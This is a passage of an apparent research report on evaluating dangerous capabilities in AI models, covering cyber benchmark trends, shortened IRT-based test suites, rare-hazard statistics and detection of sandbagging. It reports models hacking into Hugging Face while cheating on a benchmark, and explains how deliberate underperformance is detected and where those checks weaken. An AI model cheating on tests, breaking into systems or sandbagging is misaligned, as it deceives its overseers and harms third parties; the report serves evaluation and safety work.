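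Subtracting these estimates from the 7 months leaves a cyber-specific lead of about 2 months by Anthropic's index, or at least 4.5 months by Epoch's. Because the interval around the 7 months runs from 3 to 13, a 2-month lead is easily compatible with no cyber-specific ability. A lead of at least 4.5 months suggests some, though not firmly once the uncertainty in the general score is included. Some of the excess might also reflect a broader strength of Claude models, which had already done relatively well on agentic and software tasks. A general jump probably explains a good part of the cyber gain, and something more specific to cyber may explain the rest.

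### Later models

Models released after Mythos Preview allow a closer comparison, because Epoch AI has general scores for them.

| Model | Release | General score | General trend on that date | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 160.1 | 3 months ahead of trend |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | Modestly better than Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | Far above the earlier trend |

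All of these models were ahead in cyber, though none stands out on the general index. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose general score was about two points below the trend, or almost two months behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes both Sol and Mythos as very large leaps over the earlier cyber trend.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Epoch's general trend passes through the best models of each period, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger configuration that scored 161.7, so ordinary GPT-5.5 looks worse against it than it would against a trend fitted only to earlier models. The cyber trend, by contrast, predates the jump. The uncertainty interval for Sol's general score, from 158.7 to 164.4, also includes the trend value. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own domain,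 so a low score does not rule out strong cyber skills.

Anthropic's models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 5 has a general score of 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5's. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 is newer than the version Epoch scored, so part of the difference could be general progress since June. Running the same exploit tests on Opus 5 and Mythos 5, with the same tools and several attempts each, would give a cleaner comparison. Anthropic could also compare versions of one model from before and after any training on cyber tasks.

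In July, OpenAI reported that Sol and a more capable internal model had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI argues that the results of ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges had made an attack like this foreseeable. Sol's general score alone would have led people to expect a model slightly behind schedule.

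## Hazards that appear in few tasks or few attempts

Any hard enough exploit test revealed the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. Other hazards can stay hidden even when the suite contains the right test, because few models have the ability, few items reveal it, or the model succeeds in few attempts. Each kind of rarity makes a different way of saving money unreliable. Most of the evidence comes from refusal tests and other tests of single responses, and some comes from AISI's agentic cyber evaluations.

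| What is rare | Example | Saving that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability | No past model has finished a simulated attack, but the next one does | Dropping items or tests on which past models did not differ |
| Items that reveal it | Five of 5,000 questions concern one dangerous technique | Running a small subset of the items |
| Attempts that succeed | An exploit works once in a hundred tries | Running each task only a few times |

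### Items that every past model fails

Before fitting a statistical model to test results, researchers usually clean the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 5,067 of 5,255 items. They removed items without valid answers and items on which all their models got the same result, since those items can't help tell the models apart. Spagliardi and colleagues built their fixed short tests after dropping items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. They had at most 82 models per benchmark, so this removed only items on which every model got the same result. With 99 or more models, the same rule would also remove items on which a single model differed from all the others.

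This cleaning does no harm if the goal is to compare past models, but it can make a test miss a dangerous ability in a new one. If the danger threshold is an ability that no model has had so far, every past model will have failed every item at that level, so the cleaning removes exactly the items that test for it. The remaining items can show that a new model is stronger than its predecessors but not that it has reached the threshold. On a refusal test, the cleaning removes requests that every past model refused, so the test could miss the first model to comply with one.

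Choosing whole tests by correlation has the same weakness. If every past model scores zero on a test, its scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so a coverage rule has no basis for giving the test credit.

Before April 2026, no model had finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network attack. A developer who scored it as pass or fail, then dropped tests on which every model scored the same, would have removed it just before Mythos Preview completed it. The same method would have removed AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles a year earlier, when no model could solve any of them.

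One way to keep such a test is to give partial credit. AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, and this number varied between models well before any of them finished. Partial credit can also show why a model failed. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" after getting stuck in the IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

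The best argument for dropping items that every model fails is that some of them are impossible. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the flaws in ExploitGym don't let an attacker take control, however capable the attacker is. A developer can exclude impossible items by keeping only those that a human expert or a reference solution has passed. A few dozen of these would be enough for an early warning, and they need no calibration because a single verified pass counts as the warning.

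An item can also look impossible because testers gave the models too few tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 11.9 percentage points on average. Scores rose by 1.3 points or less on two software engineering benchmarks, which testers already run with large budgets. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

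Newer models also solved puzzles that older ones could not, and the gains were largest on the hardest puzzles. An attacker with a larger budget may therefore already be able to complete a task that every model fails on a small one. In the cyber tests, the models got automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct. This is realistic for many exploits, since an attacker can usually see whether one has worked.

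### Items that a short test leaves out

Suppose that 5 of a benchmark's 5,000 items reveal a hazard, and a tester runs 75 items chosen at random. The chance that the short test contains at least one of the five is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{75}{5000}\right)^5 \approx 7\%$$

Raising this chance to 50% would take about 650 items, and raising it to 95% would take about 2,250, or 45% of the benchmark. Choosing items by Fisher information could do worse than random selection. If nearly all past models got the same result on the five items, those items would carry little information about a typical model, and this method would select them last.

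Gaining the ability to pass all five items raises a model's average on the full benchmark by only 0.1 percentage points. The ranking stays the same unless another model's score is within 0.1 points of its own. A short test can therefore reproduce the full ranking exactly without including any items about the hazard. The full benchmark's average also hides the hazard, but someone who runs the full benchmark can still check the results for each item.

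Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured a similar effect on HarmBench by using system prompts to make models unusually cautious. When a model was cautious about every request, its estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, on a scale where models typically differ by about 1. When the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to prompts with a trigger phrase, the estimate rose by 0.24 to 0.35. They did not test models that had become more dangerous in one category, but such a change would probably move the estimate just as little.

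Rank correlation is therefore the wrong measure of success for a short hazard test, though Spagliardi and colleagues judged all of theirs by it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues relied mainly on the average error in the score, which has the same blind spot. Two other measures fit the purpose better:

- Sensitivity at the threshold is the share of models above the danger threshold on the full suite that the short test also places above it.
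- Worst-category error is the largest gap between the short and full tests' scores for any model in any one category.

Sensitivity is hard to establish because few models have crossed a danger threshold. If ten past models crossed it and the short test caught all ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, using a one-sided 95% bound. To show with the same confidence that its sensitivity exceeds 95%, the test would have to catch 59 such models without a miss. A developer could partly make up for the shortage by training copies of a small model, each on one hazard, and checking whether the short test flags them.

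Worst-category error can be measured without dangerous models, but very short tests will do badly on it. If 75 items cover ten categories, each category gets seven or eight items, and a category score near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. The categories also have to be narrow, because passing the five revealing items would raise the score by 25 points in a category of 20 items but by only one point in a category of 500.

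Requiring a minimum number of items from each topic doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has recognised and labelled.

### Successes that take many attempts

A model that fails a task may still succeed on a later try. If it fails $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible is the one at which $n$ straight failures would have a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

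$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Failed attempts, no successes | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

A model that failed all ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

How much a low success rate matters depends on the time and resources an attacker needs for each attempt. At a success rate of 1%, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone building exploits can run those attempts automatically and see which one worked. But each attempt at following a model's laboratory protocol may take weeks and use scarce materials, so a 1% success rate is much less useful there.

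Some scoring rules discard rare successes on purpose. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having unlocked a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts, which rules out lucky successes. A model with a 30% success rate, like the one Mythos Preview first showed on "The Last Ones", would meet that standard only 47% of the time. Majority votes are stricter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per prompt in refusal tests, because single answers from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of twenty answers on about 7.5% of prompts. A majority better reflects a model's usual behaviour, but a model that complies with a dangerous request in nine of twenty answers is still scored as refusing.

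The formula requires the attempts to be independent, meaning that no shared cause makes them fail together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. For a language model, the shared cause might be a broken tool, a tight token limit or a prompt that always triggers a refusal. If the same broken tool causes ten failures, those failures don't show that the model lacks the capability.

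Test items can also be correlated. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes items generated from a small set of seed phrases and notes that the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. If 5,000 items came from 50 templates, and a model always got the same result on items from the same template, the test would amount to 50 trials. The highest plausible success rate would be 5.8% instead of 0.06%.

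Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to what the tester sampled. If a model fails once on each of 5,000 different tasks, its average success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 0.06%, but its rate on any particular task could still be high. If it fails 5,000 times on one task, its success rate on that task is probably below 0.06%, but the tester has learned nothing about other tasks.

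The number of attempts needed also rises if a few successes appear. Using a slightly stricter two-sided bound, *KinyaMed* calculates that showing an error rate is below 1% takes 368 cases if no errors occur. To have an 80% chance of showing this, a tester needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester runs 520 harmful prompts, the size of AdvBench, and is unsure whether the model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of almost 14. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders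 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The conclusion also holds for an easier comparison. If the alternative to 1 in 1,000 were a rate of zero, a clean result would still multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.59.

Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. However, a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models provides no evidence.

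### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability of a dangerous answer instead of just recording whether one occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use the highest probabilities from a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

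Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In a made-up case, the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it falls to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, though no prompt in the test exceeded 0.01% by much.

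Jones and colleagues tried this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

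The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If 72% were within one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of these larger misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because this takes little compute. A dangerous answer can take many other forms, and counting them requires repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one sampled answer was harmful for 74%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with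 one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples. The judge that graded Llama's answers flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its error rate is similar for all models, false alarms explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

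Angell and colleagues also matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method suits refusals because the altered model refuses less often and uses knowledge it already has. Rare successes at building an exploit may be harder to amplify because they depend on skill as well as on whether the model refuses.

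Forecasts fail when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The same problem appeared in a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. An especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the forecast described only the ordinary prompts, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A short test that leaves out all five revealing items has the same problem, and extrapolating from the other items will not fix it.

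Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game, and a gentler version reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the method changes the model that the developer wants to evaluate. Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. None of these forecasting studies covers language-model agents on long tasks, where estimating even one success probability could take dozens of expensive runs.

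### What the savings can buy

Running a benchmark in full can't reveal hazards it doesn't test for. For example, a complete run of 5,000 virology questions can't show that a model can build exploits. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that cutting duplicate items frees money for a broader range of benchmarks. The fair comparison is therefore between running fewer benchmarks in full and running more benchmarks without the duplicates, on the same budget.

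With 5,000 runs, a tester could complete one benchmark of 5,000 items, or run 75 items from each of ten benchmarks and use the remaining 4,250 runs for 85 attempts at each of 50 tasks that no past model has passed. The second plan covers ten domains instead of one. If a model failed all 85 attempts at a task, its success rate on that task would probably be below 3.5%, whereas a single failure rules out almost nothing. But the second plan has only a 7% chance of including any of the five revealing items from the original benchmark, unless the tester knows to include them.

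This argument is weaker when the duplicate items are cheap questions and the extra attempts are at long agentic tasks. At the earlier estimate of $80 per thousand answers, skipping 4,925 questions saves about $390, enough to pay for the tokens in roughly 5 to 25 full-length attempts at the AAV virus-shell task. Substantial savings would have to come from dropping duplicate agentic evaluations.

Extra attempts are also not always the best use of a token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across several attempts helped most on stand-alone questions and least on tasks in a persistent computing environment. For a test of exploit building, a few long runs may reveal more than many short ones.

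## New models, trained-to tests and deliberate underperformance

Developers choose a small suite using old models' results, but a suite that worked well on those models can fail on a new one in three ways. The new model may be too capable for any of the chosen items to challenge it. The items' relative difficulty may change, for example if a new training method makes some of them much easier but not others. Two tests that used to rank models in the same order may also stop doing so. Developers may also train models on a short test whose items they know, and a model may underperform on purpose. Most of the evidence comes from general benchmarks, while the audits of deliberate underperformance used a refusal test.

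### Models stronger than the calibration models

Suppose a short test has 20 items with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, which suited the best models when the developer chose them. The test becomes much less precise as models improve:

| True ability | Chance of passing all 20 items | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.84 |
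| 4 | 95% | 2.25 |

If the danger threshold is at 3.5, a perfect score hardly helps the tester decide whether the model is above or below it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes this problem for tests that keep only the items on which some past model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. It proposes generating new items whenever a model falls outside the calibrated range and placing those items on the old ability scale. This is practical for short prompts, but for exploit building or laboratory planning, experts would have to write each new task and check that someone can solve it.

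Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how well short tests work on models stronger than those used to build the tests. They compared eleven methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 general benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. First they built each method on a random three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. Then they built each method on the weakest half and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

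| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| IRT with representative items, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On the random split, the choice of items hardly mattered. A regression that predicted the full score from results on random items did better than most methods that chose their items carefully, and searching through 10,000 sets of items improved it by only 0.2 points. But on stronger models, the regression's error was three times that of a plain average. Even with 200 items, the regression was off by 11.1 points and the plain average by 2.0.

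A regression can fail this way because it pulls unusual scores toward the average of the older models. Suppose those models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and sampling only 50 items adds an error of 6 points. The best prediction for such models moves only 58% of the way from 50% to the observed score, so a new model that scores 90% would be estimated at 73%. With 200 items the sampling error is much smaller, so this probably explains only part of the regression's error. The regression may also give weight to items that separated weak models but don't help predict the scores of strong ones.

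Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to differences between new models and old ones. They measured similarity by how often two models get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their overall scores would imply, and found that the errors were generally larger for less similar models. They report the size of the errors but not their direction. If the errors are mostly underestimates, as in the example, they would make a dangerous model look safe.

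The corrected method was the only one that beat the plain average on stronger models. It starts with the average score $\bar{y}$ on $n$ random items from a benchmark of $N$. It then uses older models' results to predict how the new model would do on each item, and compares the average prediction for the items it asked with that for the rest:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{y} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{p}_{\text{not asked}} - \bar{p}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

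If the drawn items look 5 points easier than the rest, the method subtracts about 5 points. Predictions that are too low for every item don't affect the result because they cancel out. The method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its error was only 13% lower on average, and 2% lower with 200 items.

Zhang and colleagues' split is a harder test than most developers face, since a developer can usually include its previous best model in the calibration. Li and colleagues report that their item estimates for general benchmarks transferred reasonably well to newer models and unfamiliar model families. Results for whole benchmarks are also mixed. Smola's predictions for later models ranged from fairly good to useless depending on the leaderboard, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos had more success with newly released models.

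### Items and correlations that change

Even if a test has items of the right difficulty, difficulty measured on old models may not apply to new ones. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, checked this with 66 models and 1,055 competitive programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Under the most conservative assumptions, models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% implied by their estimated ability. A tester who used only easy and medium problems would have underestimated the newer models on the hardest tasks, which are likely to be the closest to a danger threshold.

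On the agentic tasks in METR's Time Horizons, a rise in a single ability explained most of the apparent special gain on hard tasks. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether any of the special gain remained, because newer models nearly always run with newer tools. A developer could separate the effects of the model and the tools by running the new model with the old tools and the old model with the new ones.

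Rewording a question can also change its difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 small models on translated maths and general knowledge questions. After they adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the knowledge questions still differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. A new prompt or answer format might have a similar effect, so a tester who updates a hazard test shouldn't assume that the old difficulties still apply.

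Selecting the most informative questions can bias a score. In the same study, Dhar and colleagues calibrated the questions on 80% of the models, kept the most informative half, and compared the other models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on all the questions. When the selection considered discrimination as well as difficulty, the chosen knowledge questions overstated accuracy by 10 points. When it also allowed for guessing, they overstated it by 18. Selecting by difficulty alone understated accuracy by about 6 points, which would be the more dangerous error in a hazard test.

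The bias arose because informative items are not typical items, not because the models were new. The held-out models were a random fifth of the same group, and the bias was 10 points on them and 8 points on the models used for calibration. A tester can avoid this problem by predicting the full score from the estimated ability, as adaptive tests do.

Correlations between whole tests can change with a company's training priorities. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found an overall correlation of 0.72 between scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 models from ten companies. But each extra point in coding went with 1.15 extra points in science among Google's models and only 0.23 among DeepSeek's. Predictions based on coding scores overestimated the science score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 points and underestimated that of its Claude Opus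 4.6 by about 3 points.

These figures are rough because each company comparison uses only four to ten models. Five models released after Amin fitted the trend all fell within its 95% prediction interval, but that interval extends 16 points on either side of the prediction. A developer could not rely on the trend for a model predicted to score 10 points below a threshold.

### Benchmarks that stop separating models

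A chosen test can also become useless because every new model does well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get $R$, and counted a benchmark as highly saturated if $e^{-R^2}$ was at least 0.7, which means that the gap was less than 0.6 standard errors.

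The count of 29 depends on how much noise they assume. They treat a benchmark of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so 1,000 items count as about 32. When they changed this assumption, most benchmarks moved to a different saturation category, although their order stayed similar. Age was a weak guide to saturation, since 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

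Smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on the standard error, which is larger when there are fewer items. Any shortened test has the same problem. If two models' true scores are 90% and 95%, the gap is more than four standard errors with 1,000 random items but only 0.7 with 25. Choosing informative items helps, but only while their difficulty still suits the models.

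Cyber benchmarks have saturated quickly. Models had already saturated the public exploit tests by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin concluded in late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Its co-founder David Slater said its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, using additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI red-teaming, so it has an interest in reporting strong results. Slater doubts such tests show whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

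### Training to a known test

The shorter a test is, the more a developer can change its result by training on the items. A model that memorises the answers to 75 questions gets a perfect score on a test made up of those questions, but gains at most 1.5 percentage points on the full benchmark of 5,000.

Training can distort a hazard test's score in either direction. If exploit tasks leak into the training data, a model may look more dangerous than it is. But a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score. If it knows which few dangerous requests the tester will use, it could train the model to refuse them. The model would then look safer but still have the dangerous ability. This could happen without intent to cheat if the company uses the short test to choose the best version of its safety training.

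Exam boards have the same problem, because candidates memorise questions and pass them on. The boards therefore write many more questions than any one candidate sees and keep the collection secret. They also limit how often each question appears, and they withdraw sets that have been in use for a while, either temporarily or permanently.

These limits conflict with always choosing the most informative item. If an adaptive test starts every model at the same estimated ability, it gives them all the same first item, and models of similar ability then get many of the same later items. The most informative items are therefore the most likely to leak, and they also influence the result most.

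Li and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing at random among the five most informative items at each step after the first. The first item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to average ability. They randomize to avoid relying too heavily on particular types of item, but this also spreads use more evenly across items.

Limiting how often the best items can be used makes tests longer. Suppose a bank has 12 excellent items with a discrimination of 2 and many ordinary ones with a discrimination of 1, all of the right difficulty. A test can reach a standard error of 0.3 with the 12 excellent items alone. If each of these may appear in only a third of tests, the average test contains four of them and also needs 29 ordinary items, or 33 in total.

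Keeping questions secret may protect AI evaluations less than it protects human exams. An exam board can count how many people have seen a question, but such a count is less useful for AI because a company may be able to record a question that an outside tester sends to a model on its servers. A single run could then expose the question to everyone who trains that company's next model. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They recommend updating benchmarks regularly and rotating hidden subsets.

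Rotation also requires a large bank of tasks, and many agentic hazard tests have only ten to fifty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that exam designers increasingly use language models to write questions, which allows much larger banks than people could write themselves. Software can also predict a question's difficulty from its text, so designers need to test the question on few or no people. These methods would be easiest to adopt for question sets, since difficulty predictions for agentic tasks are still rough.

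### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might sandbag because someone told it to, or because it learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. When a model sandbags, a low score is poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

IRT can help to detect sandbagging because it predicts which items a model should pass as well as how many. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. Passing only the easy item has a probability of 81%, while passing only the hard one has a probability of 1%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is 81 times less likely. For a whole test, the tester adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

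$$l = \sum_j \left[\, y_j \ln P_j + (1 - y_j)\ln(1 - P_j) \,\right]$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The tester then subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result means that the answers fit together badly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench requests. They used system prompts to make models unusually cautious and to tell them they were being evaluated. They set the alarm to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

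| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by the answer pattern |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only (targeted) | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with a trigger phrase (triggered) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request (uniform) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is uniformly more cautious gives consistent answers, so they look like those of an ordinary model with a different level of refusal. To catch these cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the model's level from 40 items and compared it with an earlier estimate for the same model. This flagged 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind. The 10% false-alarm rate applies only to the answer-pattern check, so the combined rate is at least 10%.

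The detection rates are uncertain because there were only about 30 runs of each kind. For targeted sandbagging, the 95% interval is 74% to 98%. If one model in a hundred sandbagged this way, the check would flag about nine sandbagging models and 99 honest ones out of every thousand tested, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore far from proof, but it is a good reason to test the model again with better elicitation.

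The results may not carry over to dangerous capability evaluations. The models refused more requests because of a prompt, whereas a model that sandbags on an exploit test must fail tasks it can do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models acting on a prompt may be easier to catch than models that scheme, and they did not test any model trained to evade the checks. A new model also has no earlier result for comparison, and if it sandbagged from the start, none of its results would show its full ability.

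A real but unusual ability could also trigger the alarm. A model trained heavily on one kind of exploit might pass hard tasks of that kind but fail easier tasks of another kind. This false alarm would be useful in a hazard test, because it points to an ability that may not show in the overall score.

Adaptive testing makes the answer-pattern check much weaker because it mostly selects items that the model has about an even chance of passing. If the chance is exactly one half for every item, all answer patterns are equally likely and none looks suspicious. Detecting sandbagging therefore requires some items that are clearly too easy for the model and some that are clearly too hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of their audit with 100 of the 196 items and got nearly the same results, but they did not report the check for tests as short as ten or 25 items.

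Stored answers can also show whether a service still offers the model that a tester examined. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers from online model services with answers they had collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. After two months, one service gave different results on 34% of TruthfulQA questions, whereas ordinary variation would account for about 2%.

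### Keeping a short test up to date

A developer who adds new items has to put them on the same ability scale as the old ones. Zero on that scale is usually the average ability of the models used for calibration, so the scale shifts when those models improve. Suppose three items have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 in the old calibration, and −1, 0 and 1 in a new calibration on stronger models. Values on the new scale are 2 units lower, so a danger threshold of 3.5 on the old scale becomes 1.5 on the new one. A developer who left it at 3.5 would clear models well above the intended limit.

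When the spread of the difficulties changes too, the conversion is

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\left(\theta_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{new}}\right) + m_{\text{old}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shared items' difficulties in each calibration. The shared items don't all have to keep exactly the same properties, but one that has leaked or become much easier can distort the conversion. Dhar and colleagues provide a model for checking this. They used the most stable quarter of the items to align the scales, then tested each of the others for a change in difficulty.

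Models that have taken both versions of a test can also link them. Li and colleagues calibrated separate groups of items and aligned the scales using models that had answered all of them. AI developers have an advantage over exam boards because they can rerun an old model on new items years later, if they have kept the model and its tools. Outsiders depend on published scores, and companies stop reporting scores on older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 has a reported score on MMLU or MATH-500, two benchmarks that many earlier models share.

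Refitting the item estimates and correlations as new results arrive keeps them relevant to current models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in their summary of the safety benchmark study that future models will need their own calibration. The method in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* does this without reanalysing earlier data. It calibrates each period's data once and combines the result with the earlier estimates, so the work needed for an update depends on the amount of new data.

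Refitting only works for items and tests that the developer still runs. If the developer runs only the short suite on every new model, it won't notice when scores on a skipped test stop following scores on the other tests. So the developer has to run the full suite from time to time, especially when a model scores near the top of the short test, comes from a new training method, or has an unusual pattern of answers. Between full runs, the developer could run two randomly chosen skipped tests on each release. With ten skipped tests, each would be run about once every five releases.

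A developer can detect that a short test no longer works by also running a small random sample of items from the full benchmark. Suppose the short test predicts a score of 40%, but the model passes 60% of 50 random items. The gap is nearly three standard errors, which is enough reason to run the whole benchmark. If the scores match, the developer learns less, because 50 random items will usually miss a hazard that only a few items reveal.

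## Weighing the cost of a test against the cost of a missed hazard

A developer with a short suite must decide which of the tests left out of it to run on each new model. That depends partly on how closely the other tests predict the omitted test's score. A test is worth running if its result could change what the developer does and the harm this would prevent justifies the price. No developer appears to have published such a calculation for a dangerous capability evaluation, so the dollar figures below are illustrative. The rules on lighter testing come from published codes and company policies.

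### The value of one test

Suppose the results so far leave a chance $h$ that a model has a hazardous ability. If the ability is there, a further test finds it with probability $s$, and finding it averts a loss $L$. On a safe model, the test raises a false alarm with probability $f$, which costs $A$. Running the test costs $c$. The expected net value of the test is

$$V = h\,s\,L - (1-h)\,f\,A - c$$

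The test pays for itself if $V$ is above zero. Without false alarms, this happens once $L$ exceeds $c/(hs)$.

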